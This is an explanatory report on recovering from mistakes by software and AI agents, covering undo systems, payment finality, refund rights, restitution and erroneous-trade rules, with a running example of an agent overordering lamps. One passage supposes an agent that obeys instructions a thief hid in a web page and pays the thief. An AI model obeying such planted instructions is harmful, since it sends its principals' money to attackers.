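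Replay works because the log records what people asked for. A program in front of the server logs each request, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one", before the server handles it. Replaying a log of the server's own changes would repeat the faulty filter's decisions. Brown and Patterson also gave every message a permanent identifier, because email programs number the messages in a folder and those numbers change when a message arrives or leaves. Without the identifier, a replayed "delete message 5" could delete the wrong message.

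The system cannot undo what people have already seen or done. If the corrected filter removes a message that a user has read, the system can only put a note in the mailbox explaining the change. If a user deleted a message after reading text that the replay alters, the system cancels the deletion and lets the user decide again. Wrongly rejected mail is harder to handle, because a sender who has received a final failure notice may have already phoned or written to someone else. The system therefore does not deliver the original message on replay once the sender has received that notice. It sends a provisional notice immediately and holds back the final one, typically for four hours, which gives the operator about that long to recover rejected mail. Brown and Patterson did not try to unsend mail that had already gone out over the internet.

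Replay can also be slow. With 10,000 simulated users at peak load, rewinding took almost ten minutes, and replaying half an hour of activity would take about another 23. Meanwhile, users could read their mail but not change anything, and new deliveries had to wait. Disk space also limits how far back replay can go, since about three weeks of logs would fill a 120-gigabyte disk. A month-old snapshot would then be of limited use, because the system would have no record of the first week after it was taken.

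### Selective undo across several services

Replaying everything is wasteful if the mistake affected only a small part of the work. Selective undo removes the mistake and recomputes only what depended on it. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, built a system called Aire that does this and passes the repair from one web service to another. Each service keeps old versions of its database rows and logs which requests read or changed them. Once an administrator has identified the mistaken request, the repair proceeds in four steps:

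1. Aire returns the rows that the request changed to their earlier values.
2. It finds later requests that may have read or changed those rows, and runs them again without the mistake.
3. It does the same for the rows that those requests used, until it has found every affected request.
4. If the service sent anything to another service that would now be different, Aire sends that service a correction, and the repair continues there.

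In the main test, the administrator of a login service mistakenly turned on an option that accepted any email address as verified. An attacker used it to join a question-and-answer forum under someone else's name and posted a question containing code, which the forum copied to a code-sharing site. The administrator then used Aire to cancel the request that had turned on the option. Aire removed the false account, the question and the copied code, and kept the questions that 100 legitimate users had posted in the meantime. On the forum, it reran 105 of 2,196 requests, most of them from users who had viewed a list that included the attacker's question. Repairing the forum took 84 seconds, compared with 178 seconds for the original activity.

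When Gray described this kind of repair in 1981, most database designers had rejected it because of the bookkeeping it required. Aire reduces that burden by logging requests as they arrive and working out which ones depended on the mistake only when someone asks for a repair. It still used 19% to 30% more processing power and stored 6 to 9 kilobytes per request.

Aire can undo unauthorised changes but not unauthorised reading. In the test, a user had already downloaded the attacker's code, and the code-sharing site could only notify that user. The forum had also emailed a daily summary that included the attacker's question, so Aire sent the forum's administrator a version without it. If a service is offline or its login details have expired, the correction waits in a queue. If a service doesn't run Aire, or has deleted the relevant logs, an administrator has to take over. In the lamp case,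 the shop could run Aire on its own systems, but the repair would stop at the supplier unless the supplier ran it too.

An AI agent among the services would also make repair harder. Chandra and colleagues argue that the repair eventually finishes, but they assume that rerunning a request is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result. Aire achieves this by recording chance elements, such as random numbers, and reusing them. Reusing them doesn't help when an agent receives a corrected figure, because the agent has to decide again, and someone would have to check whatever it does next.

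### Errors that one task passes to another

An agent can spread a mistake through its own work with no other program involved. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three business analyses with 58 questions in total. The agents received all the questions in an analysis at once, and many answers relied on the same intermediate results. For four combinations of model and agent software, the researchers traced every answer that lost marks to the origin of the error.

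A root failure is an answer that the agent got wrong independently and that made at least one other answer fail by being reused. An inherited failure is an answer that went wrong because it reused another question's result. Root failures accounted for 13.3% of the lost points and inherited failures for 29%. The remaining 57.8% came from independent errors that affected only one answer. On average, each root failure caused about two other answers to fail.

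In one run, an agent using the model Claude Opus 4.8 had to sort a travel company's advertising images into groups by subject. It described a single image, wrote a list of twelve generic labels and used them to sort all the images. This recovered at most four of the six real groups. Four later answers about audiences, budgets and advertising strategy relied on these groups and also failed. The agent had already written those answers, so it would have had to work them out again even if the groups were corrected.

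Reusing a wrong result does not always produce a wrong answer. In the travel and customer-support analyses, between 29% and 64% of the answers that the researchers graded against a root's result failed because of it, depending on the analysis and the agent. Some of the other answers needed only the correct part of the result, and some agents had worked out the result again instead of reusing it. A record of which answers used a result therefore gives an operator a list of answers to recheck, some of which will be correct.

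Preventing root errors can matter more than reducing independent ones. On the travel analysis, OpenAI's Codex lost 23% of the available points to independent errors, while CoCo, using the same model, lost 30%. But Codex lost 41% overall, and CoCo lost only 30% because it made no root errors. CoCo is made by Snowflake, where several of the researchers work. If an operator has time to check only a few of an agent's results, it makes sense to check those that the most other answers use.

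AvalancheBench tested agents that each worked alone. Jarmak points out that when several agents work together, the spread depends on how they are connected. In a pipeline, one agent's error contaminates the work of later agents, whereas a shared system that records where each result came from can keep an error local. The agents may also belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that interactions between such agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The shop can correct its stock figure and rerun its own reordering program, but if the supplier's agent has already planned a week of deliveries around 1,000 lamps, only the supplier can make it redo the plan.

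## When does a mistaken payment become final?

The shop's agent has told the bank to pay the lamp supplier $20,000 instead of $2,000. Once that payment is final, nobody can revoke it, but the shop may still get its money back. Some laws give the payer a right to a refund after finality, and a recipient can always choose to return the money. But even with a perfect legal claim, the shop may recover nothing if the recipient has emptied the account and disappeared. Finality, the right to a refund and the chance of finding the money are therefore separate questions.

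### From the instruction to the withdrawal

A bank transfer goes through five stages:

1. **Instruction.** The agent sends the shop's bank an order with the amount and the supplier's account number.
2. **Acceptance.** The bank checks that the order really came from the shop and that the account holds enough money, and then acts on it.
3. **Clearing.** The payment system passes the details to the supplier's bank and works out what the banks owe each other.
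4. **Settlement.** The shop's bank pays the supplier's bank, often through accounts that both hold at the central bank.
5. **Withdrawal.** The supplier's bank credits the supplier, who can then spend the money or move it.

The shop can cancel freely only at the first stage. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the US state law on bank transfers, a cancellation takes effect if it reaches the shop's bank in time for the bank to act on it before accepting the order. After that, the bank has to agree and also cancel any order it has sent onward. Once the supplier's bank has accepted the payment, that bank has to agree too, and Article 4A allows cancellation only if the payment was unauthorised or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid someone who was not entitled to the money, or paid more than the recipient was entitled to.

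The last of these probably doesn't cover the lamp order, despite the resemblance. The agent ordered 1,000 lamps, so the payment matches the invoice. The mistake was in the purchase, and a bank has no reason to treat the payment as wrong. If the agent had instead ordered 100 lamps and added a zero to the payment, the supplier would have had no claim to the extra $18,000. Contract law determines whether the shop can get out of the purchase.

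On an instant payment system, all five stages can take a few seconds. FedNow, which the US central bank opened in 2023, runs day and night and settles each payment individually. But under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), a receiving bank that has doubts about a payment can accept it without crediting the customer. The payment has then settled between the banks, but the recipient can't spend the money. The bank has until midnight Eastern Time on the next business day to report whether it has credited, blocked or rejected the payment or is still reviewing it. If it rejects the payment, it must send the money back. A mistaken payment is much easier to recover during such a review.

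### Why payment systems don't unwind transfers

A payment system could in principle cancel a mistaken transfer as a database cancels a transaction. But other banks will have relied on the transfer, so cancelling it could force the system to cancel later payments too, much like a cascading abort in a database.

Suppose that during one day, Bank A owes Bank B $100 million, B owes Bank C $90 million, and C owes A $80 million. Many systems save money and effort by netting, which replaces all these debts with a single amount for each bank:

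A: 80 − 100 = −20

B: 100 − 90 = +10

C: 90 − 80 = +10

Instead of moving $270 million, the system collects $20 million from A and pays $10 million each to B and C. Suppose A fails and the system removes every transfer to or from A. B no longer receives its $100 million but still owes C $90 million, so instead of receiving $10 million, it must find $90 million the same evening. If B has only $50 million available, it defaults as well, and C is short of money it may already have promised to someone else.

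To prevent this, regulators require a definite point at which a payment becomes final. The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, are the international standards for payment and settlement systems. Principle 8 requires clear and certain final settlement by the end of the day the payment is due, and during the day or in real time where necessary. A system must also define when participants can no longer revoke an unsettled payment.

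The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC on settlement finality in payment and securities settlement systems* (1998) gives such rules legal force. Each system sets the moment after which neither a participant nor anyone else may revoke an order. If the bank that sent the order becomes insolvent, the order still stands as long as it entered the system before the insolvency proceedings opened. Laws that set aside transactions made before those proceedings cannot be used to unwind a netting. In 2024, the European Union widened the directive so that payment firms and electronic money issuers can take part in these systems alongside banks.

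The directive protects the payment system without removing the payer's other rights. Its preamble allows anyone to claim money back after, for instance, fraud or a technical error, as long as the claim does not revoke the original order or unwind the netting. The payer therefore cannot have the payment reversed but can seek compensation. If the supplier has to refund the shop, the original transfer remains valid, so the other banks are unaffected.

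### Asking for the money back

A payer can demand little after a FedNow payment settles. The shop can't use FedNow's return procedure directly, so it has to persuade its own bank to send a return request to the supplier's bank. The Federal Reserve Banks tell banks to send such requests within 60 calendar days of settlement, but this limit doesn't apply to reports of fraud.

The supplier's bank can agree to return all or part of the money, refuse, or say that it needs to investigate. It should answer by midnight on the next business day, and an investigation should end within ten business days. These response times are strong recommendations. If the supplier's bank doesn't answer, the shop's bank can ask again. If the supplier's bank agrees, it sends the money as a payment return, which FedNow processes like an ordinary payment.

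A bank should request the return of a mistaken FedNow payment within 60 days, but nobody holds the money in the meantime. A supplier that receives $20,000 at 10:00 can spend it at 10:01, so a request made on the second day meets the deadline but may not recover anything. In practice, how long the payment remains recoverable depends much more on what the recipient does than on the official deadline.

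A payment over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, becomes final when the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank or sends it the payment order, whichever happens first. The Federal Reserve Banks' *On the Wire* (2025) mentions forms for requesting a return and for responding to such a request.

### How the rules compare

Some other systems give the payer more than a chance to ask for the money back. The table compares the main US and European rules for payments the payer authorised by mistake and payments the payer never authorised. ACH is the network that carries most US payroll and bill payments, and SEPA is the common system for payments in euros.

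| System | When the payment is final | An authorised mistake | An unauthorised payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedwire | When the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank or sends it the order | The sender's bank can ask for a return, with no fixed deadline in Article 4A; the other bank may refuse | A business can claim a refund unless the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure; it must object within a year of learning of the payment |
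| FedNow | At settlement, within seconds | The sender's bank can ask, normally within 60 days; the other bank may refuse | Consumers should report it within 60 days of the bank's statement |
| US ACH | At settlement between the banks, subject to later returns and reversals | The sender can reverse a duplicate or a wrong amount, date or recipient within five banking days of settlement | A bank can return a consumer's unauthorised debit for 60 days, but usually has only two banking days for a business's |
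| US credit cards | No single moment, since a dispute can take money back from a merchant after settlement | Consumers can dispute billing errors within 60 days of the statement; card networks often allow 120 days for specified reasons | The cardholder owes at most $50 |
| SEPA instant transfer | When the money reaches the recipient, within ten seconds | If the account number was wrong, the payer's bank must try to recover the money, but the recipient may refuse | The payer has up to 13 months to report it and claim a refund |
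| SEPA direct debit (consumer scheme) | At settlement between the banks, subject to later refunds | The payer can claim a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason | The payer has up to 13 months |
| Bitcoin | Never with complete certainty; many recipients wait for six blocks, or about an hour | Only the recipient can send the money back | The same |

Direct debits give payers the strongest rights, because the recipient starts the payment and could take too much. A consumer whose agent signed up for the wrong subscription can reclaim a debit up to eight weeks old without proving anything, but the refund doesn't cancel the subscription, and the company may still demand its money. With an instant transfer, the payer starts the payment, so the rules rely on checks beforehand. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number and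 warn the payer if they don't match. This would catch a payment to the wrong supplier, but not a payment to the right supplier for 900 lamps too many.

An ACH reversal comes closest to an undo command, but it can fail too. It takes the money back out of the supplier's account, and if the account is empty, the supplier's bank can return the reversal unpaid. The shop would also need a permitted reason. ACH rules allow a reversal when the amount wasn't what the sender intended, which is broader than Article 4A's test of what the recipient was entitled to. The shop could argue that it intended to pay $2,000, but the supplier could answer that the shop intended to pay the invoice, and it's unclear who would win.

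ACH rules also continue to change. In October 2025, the members of Nacha (2025), which writes them, approved nine amendments, including one on the code banks use to return "questionable" payments they have already posted to an account. An operator has to check the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circulars* often. The current terms for Fedwire and ACH took effect on 5 January 2026, and FedNow's on 1 April.

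A consumer may have rights that the payment system's own rules don't provide. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protects consumers, overrides the rules for FedNow transfers where the two conflict, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the Federal Reserve's Regulation J. The shop can't rely on the Act, which covers only consumers' accounts.

On a blockchain, no bank stands between the payer and the recipient, so there is nobody to ask for a return. A Bitcoin payment becomes more likely to be final as each new block, added every ten minutes on average, makes it harder for anyone to replace the history that contains the payment. A stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, does have a company that issues it. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at a particular address. This can stop a thief from spending them, but it doesn't return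 them to the payer.

European law doesn't yet make clear how finality applies to distributed ledgers, the kind of shared record that a blockchain keeps. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on settlement finality* (2025) would replace the 1998 directive and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted proposal for a regulation on settlement finality*, clarify how the finality rules apply to these ledgers.

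### How much money banks manage to freeze

The best public evidence on stopping payments after they have been sent comes from fraud cases. A team at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) asks banks to freeze stolen money before the thief can move it. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025. Thieves had tried to take $1.164 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%.

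That percentage applies to a small and favourable group of cases. The centre received more than a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Banks froze an amount equal to about 3% of those losses. KSL NewsRadio (2026) reported that the process doesn't work for every type of payment, and more than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency.

Money sent abroad seems harder to recover. Banks froze $507 million of $833 million, or 61%, in transfers to accounts inside the United States, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Subtracting the domestic figures from the overall totals leaves 326 international cases, in which banks froze $172 million of about $331 million, or 52%.

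The success rate has also fallen. The FBI's *2020 IC3 Report* put it at nearly 82% of $462 million, and for domestic transfers in 2023 the FBI figures work out at 71% of $758 million. Faster payments may be part of the reason, but the mix of crimes has changed too. In 2025, the team handled more account takeovers, in which a thief gets into the victim's account and may make 50 or more transfers to different banks at once. Each bank then has to act before the thief moves the money. The decline therefore doesn't show how much the recovery window for a single payment has shrunk, if at all.

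Victims also don't always get frozen money back. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, works with foreign authorities to stop stolen money that has gone abroad. Between 20 January 2025 and mid-April 2026, its programme stopped $268.2 million and recovered $157.3 million for victims, about 59% of the amount stopped. If that share also applied to the FBI's international cases, victims would get back roughly 30 cents for every dollar stolen. The true figure could well be higher, since some frozen money is returned only after a long legal process.

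Everyone involved says that speed matters, but there is little evidence on how much. FinCEN says it is most likely to recover the money if the victim reports the transfer to law enforcement within 72 hours. CertifID's *Wire transfer fraud recovery* quotes Matt O'Neill, a former US Secret Service official, as saying that success rates typically fell to "the low single digits" after 24 hours. CertifID sells protection against wire fraud, so it has a reason to stress urgency. Neither source gives recovery rates by hour, so they don't show whether recovery is very unlikely on the second and third days or only less likely than on the first.

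Individual cases show how much recovery depends on what the recipient has done with the money. In August 2025, some home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a thief who had impersonated their attorneys. Involving their own bank didn't help, and neither did their attorneys' attempts to reach the recipient bank, but when the FBI team contacted that bank, the full amount was still in the account. In another case, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to an account that the team had asked a bank to freeze a month earlier because of a different theft. Because of that freeze, the receiving bank questioned the new transfer, and the city's bank was able to recall it. The FBI chose these cases as success stories, so they don't show what usually happens.

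These figures are only an analogy for agents' mistakes. A mistaken payment to the lamp supplier should be easier to recover in one respect, because the supplier has an address and a reputation and probably doesn't plan to empty its account before anyone notices, as a thief would. But a bank that would freeze a thief's account has no reason to freeze the supplier's, and the supplier may believe that the money is its own. The FBI's team handles fraud and doesn't help customers who regret a purchase. The fraud data are therefore most useful as a warning about agents' payments to strangers, especially if someone has tricked the agent into paying a thief.

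### When an agent buys the wrong thing

The law treats unauthorised payments very differently from mistakes. US law mostly suggests that an agent's wrong purchase is a mistake.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, defines an unauthorised transfer from a consumer's bank account as one that someone else starts without actual authority and from which the consumer gets no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given a card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, this exclusion applies even if that person exceeds the authority the consumer gave. If you lend a friend your debit card to buy a $20 lamp and the friend spends $200, your bank doesn't owe you the difference.

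These rules were written with people in mind, and an AI agent may not be a "person" under them, but that probably doesn't help the consumer. If the agent is legally like the friend, the consumer gave it access and bears the loss. If it is software, the natural reading is that the consumer made the transfer using a tool, as with a banking app. A purchase within the limits the consumer set looks authorised in either case. A purchase beyond those limits is more arguable, but the example of the friend suggests that the consumer could still bear the loss.

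Under the Truth in Lending Act, whether a credit card charge is authorized depends on whether the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists if the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that the user may act for the cardholder. Someone who connects a card to a shopping agent has arguably given merchants that impression. Cardholders can still dispute an agent's purchase for the usual reasons, such as undelivered goods or a double charge, but not because the agent bought too many of an item.

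The shop is a business, so its bank transfers fall under Article 4A. If the shop and its bank have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can generally treat any order that passes the procedure as the shop's own. An order from an agent that logs in with the shop's real credentials will pass the procedure.

Several companies have built systems that record more precisely what an agent may buy. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives an agent its own payment token in place of the customer's card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published that October, helps merchants distinguish approved agents from other automated traffic. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, goes furthest towards recording what the customer authorised. A customer who is present signs a "cart mandate" that lists the exact items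 and price. Before an agent shops alone, the customer signs an "intent mandate" with conditions such as a maximum price.

If the shop's owner had signed an intent mandate for "desk lamps, up to $25,000", the purchase of 1,000 lamps would be within it, and the signed record would weaken the owner's case by proving that the agent had permission. If the mandate had said "100 desk lamps, up to $2,500", the record would show that the agent had exceeded its permission. Better still, the supplier's software could have checked the order against the mandate and rejected it. But a mandate is only evidence, and the card network's rules and the law still determine who pays.

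When the customer approves each purchase, as with OpenAI's Dots, it is even clearer that they authorised the payment. A customer who taps "approve" on a screen that shows 1,000 lamps will find it hard to argue later that the purchase was unauthorised.

A harder case is an agent that follows instructions a thief has hidden in a web page. The consumer gave the agent access but never wanted to pay the thief, and rules written for cards lent to friends don't make clear who should bear the loss. Either way, the consumer should tell the bank at once that the agent may no longer make payments. This gives the bank a chance to catch the first payment before the thief withdraws the money. It should also strengthen the consumer's claim over any later transfers, because Regulation E doesn't treat transfers by a person the consumer gave access to as unauthorized until the consumer gives this notice.

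## What can be recovered once a counterparty has relied on the mistake?

If the shop's agent orders 100 lamps but pays for 1,000, the shop can claim back the extra $18,000 even after the payment is final. Lawyers call this restitution, the return of a benefit that the recipient has no right to keep. The supplier's actions before it learns of the mistake can reduce or defeat the claim.

### When a recipient has to pay the money back

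A careless payer can usually still claim the money back. New York courts have said since the nineteenth century that people can recover mistaken payments however negligent they were, according to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. An owner who let an agent pay bills unchecked can therefore still demand the money back.

A bigger obstacle is that money can be recovered only if the recipient had no right to it. The supplier in the original lamp story has a right to its $20,000 unless the shop can get out of the contract.

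The recipient may also have a defence, such as change of position, which can help if they believed the money was theirs and did something with it that they would not otherwise have done. If the supplier spent $5,000 of the $18,000 on a staff party it held only because it seemed to have had a good month, a court might order it to repay only $13,000. If it spent the $5,000 on rent, it would still owe the full amount, because it had to pay rent anyway.

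Good-faith purchase protects someone who gave something of value for the money or goods without notice of the mistake. Discharge for value similarly lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment towards a debt if they didn't mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. In the leading New York case, *Banque Worms* (1991), a company told its bank to repay a loan and then withdrew the instruction, but the bank sent the lender nearly $2 million anyway. The lender had already asked for repayment and had no reason to suspect an error, so New York's highest court let it keep the money.

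These defences matter more as the money moves on. Suppose a payroll agent mistakenly sends $10,000 to Ana, a former employee, who reasonably believes it is an overdue bonus. The table shows roughly how the employer's claim might develop in a US court.

| What happens | Claim against Ana | Claim against Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana receives the money | $10,000 | None | $10,000 |
| Ana spends $2,000 on a holiday she would not otherwise have taken | $8,000 | None | $8,000 |
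| Ana gives $5,000 to her brother, Ben | $3,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Ben buys a boat from Carla for $5,000, and could resell it for $4,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| The boat sinks, uninsured | $3,000 | None | $3,000 |

The gift doesn't reduce the employer's total claim, because Ben gave nothing in return, but the employer now has to pursue two people. Carla owes nothing, since she gave up a boat for her $5,000. The employer has now lost $7,000 of its claim, although nobody in the chain behaved badly.

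If the employer had told Ana about the mistake before she booked the holiday, she would have owed the full $10,000 whatever she did with it afterwards. A prompt notice can therefore protect a claim long before any money comes back. An agent can send one in seconds once it or its owner has noticed the mistake.

### Citibank's $894 million

The cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016 and did not have to repay it until September 2023. Citibank administered the loan. On 11 August 2020, the bank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and direct the principal into an internal account. Redirecting the principal required settings in three fields, but the employee who entered the payment filled in only one. Two colleagues checked the transaction and approved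 it. The software warned that money would leave the bank, as the interest was supposed to, but did not show the amount. Citibank sent 315 lenders the entire outstanding principal, about $894 million, out of its own funds.

An employee spotted the discrepancy during a routine check the next morning. Citibank's staff at first blamed the software. The bank began asking for its money back at 2:25 that afternoon, about 20 hours after the payment.

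Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten others, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had a strong incentive to keep it because Revlon appeared insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A lender who returned $100 got back a claim worth $20 to $30.

Citibank filed the first of three lawsuits six days after the payment, and the court quickly barred the lenders from moving the money. In February 2021, after a trial, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that they could keep it. The lenders had received exactly what Revlon owed them, and Furman found it reasonable for them to believe that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had sent nearly $1 billion intentionally.

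Citibank appealed and asked for the freeze to continue. It warned that the lenders might otherwise pass the money to hundreds of investors, who could move it again and make it almost impossible to trace (Bloomberg, *Citibank Seeks Freeze on Erroneous Transfers During Appeal*). The disputed money stayed frozen throughout the appeal (Hill, 2022, *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*).

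In September 2022, the Second Circuit overturned Furman's decision for two reasons. The loan was not due for another three years, so the lenders, unlike the one in *Banque Worms*, had no right to the money yet. They had also seen enough warning signs that a prudent investor with something to lose would have phoned Citibank:

- Nobody had told them about an early repayment, although the loan agreement required notice.
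- Revlon seemed unable to find nearly $1 billion.
- If Revlon had wanted to retire the loan, it could have bought much of it on the market for far less.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had made an offer to other creditors in order to avoid having to repay this loan early.

In December 2022, the ten managers agreed to return their share of the $504 million that the lenders still had, according to American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory*. About three quarters of the mistaken payments had come back by then, lawyers for both sides said in a letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022). Citibank had noticed the mistake in about 15 hours and started asking for the money five hours later, but it took 28 months to reach an agreement on the last of it.

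The freeze probably mattered as much as the final ruling. Without it, Citibank might have won the appeal and then had to pursue hundreds of investors, some of them with defences like Ben's or Carla's. A small shop could ask a court for the same kind of order, but the legal fees might well exceed the $18,000 in dispute. As a cheaper remedy, many US loan agreements now include a clause that obliges lenders to return mistaken payments, so the bank doesn't have to argue about what the lenders should have suspected.

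### A reversal that broke a contract

Citibank had no technical means of taking its money back. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, could reverse any trade on its platform, but its customer B2C2 successfully sued it for doing so.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the offers to buy and sell on its trading platform, so the program stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April, so few offers were left that the platform wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.

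B2C2's trading program set its prices based on other offers on the platform. When there were too few offers, it used a fallback price that its programmer had set at 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, the two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin.

The next day, Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the transfers, even though a filled order was "irreversible" under its terms. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that Quoine had broken its contract. Quoine had posted a risk notice on its website saying that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that nothing in the contract allowed this. Quoine had no claim in restitution either, because B2C2 had received the bitcoin under valid contracts and so had a right to it, just as the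 lamp supplier has a right to payment of its invoice.

The court treated the reversal as wrongful but did not order Quoine to return B2C2's bitcoin. Bitcoin's price had risen so much by the time of the trial judgment that the judge decided such an order would cause too much hardship. B2C2 had to seek damages instead.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers were mistaken about the price. This argument depended on what B2C2 knew about their mistake, but nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when its program made them.

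The trial judge looked at what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, was thinking when he wrote the program. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin mainly to keep the program running, and saw no real possibility that anyone would pay it. The judge called this opportunistic but not sinister.

The appeal court extended the period for assessing the programmer's knowledge up to the point when the program made the contract, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. The court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the program's offer, and had tried to profit from that. Someone who wrote a program innocently could therefore lose the trades if they later realised that the other side might be mistaken and let the program run to exploit this, which Boonen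 had not done.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, explains that he would have let a court set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. A price 250 times the market rate seems to meet that test easily.

Mance's approach also suits AI agents better. The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, which made the programmer's intentions a good guide to what it would do. A company that uses a language model to trade has no programmer who chose each response in advance. The agent's logs might include a remark that a price looks like a mistake, followed by an order to buy. It's unclear whether a court would treat that remark as the company's knowledge. If it didn't, a company could profit from obvious errors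 as long as no employee read the logs.

### Cancelling share trades

US stock markets largely avoid arguments about what a counterparty knew by fixing in advance which trades they will cancel. The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, showed the value of this. That evening, the exchanges decided to cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from those before the crash, a limit nobody could have known while trading. Anyone who had bought shares at a crash price and quickly resold them could lose the purchase but still have to deliver the shares. By mid-June, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was seeking comments on new rules for such trades, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*.

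Under the exchanges' rules, someone who wants a trade cancelled generally has to file a request within 30 minutes of the trade. FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, has a similar rule for off-exchange trades in listed shares. Its officers review most of these trades on their own initiative, and they normally have to act within 30 minutes of learning of a trade. Even in extraordinary circumstances, they must act before trading starts the next day. The table gives the price limits in FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, which are usually measured from the last sale before the trade.

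| Share price or event | Difference required in normal hours, for shares without price bands | Difference required outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities affected within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities affected within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

For example, if a share last sold for $40 and an agent buys it in the evening for $43, the trade stands, but if the agent pays $44, FINRA can cancel the trade.

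During the day, most shares trade within price bands, which move with the market and are meant to prevent trades at extreme prices. When FINRA (2022) proposed making its cancellation rule permanent, it also limited reviews. It now reviews a daytime trade in these shares only in special cases, such as when the bands were unavailable or a broker's technical fault produced a trade outside them.

Under these rules, whether a trade can be cancelled depends mainly on its price. If an agent buys 1,000 shares instead of 100 at the market price, the trade stands even if the agent's owner complains immediately. The owner can sell the extra 900 shares and bear any loss, but this compensates for the mistake without cancelling the trade.

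Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had to do this on a very large scale. On 1 August 2012, while handling 212 small customer orders, its software sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. That is about 1,500 trades a second. While trying to stop the orders, Knight's staff removed new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

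The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30% from the opening price. It used that threshold, the highest available, because Knight's faulty orders had affected far more than 20 stocks. Most of Knight's trades were at prices much closer to normal, so they stood. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales. It lost more than $460 million, roughly 7% of those two sums combined, and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

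The 30% limit makes cancellation hardest when a malfunction is most widespread. A widespread malfunction also has more counterparties, and many will have resold their shares or made offsetting trades within seconds. One reason FINRA's rule gives for the limit is that so many trades may be involved that the market needs immediate finality. Cancelling Knight's trades would have reduced its loss by creating new losses for firms that had done nothing wrong.

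### When the mistake is the agent's

Ordinary purchases have no such price limits. The main US statute on electronic dealings is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. Under the Act, two programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it. Section 10 covers errors. The official commentary gives the example of an order for 100 widgets that becomes an order for 1,000.

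The section provides two ways to escape such an order. One applies if both sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one followed it. Suppose the shop and supplier had agreed that the supplier would query any unusually large order, but the supplier's system didn't. The shop could escape the order if the query would have revealed the error.

The other rule applies to an individual who makes an error when dealing with a company's program, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering lamps on a website with no confirmation page can cancel, but only if they notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have not used or benefited from them. Using even one of the lamps could therefore end the right to cancel.

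This second rule probably doesn't cover mistakes by AI agents. It applies to an error "made by the individual", and in the lamp order the agent made the error. When both the buyer and the seller use agents, no individual takes part in the exchange. Section 10 then leaves the matter to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake.

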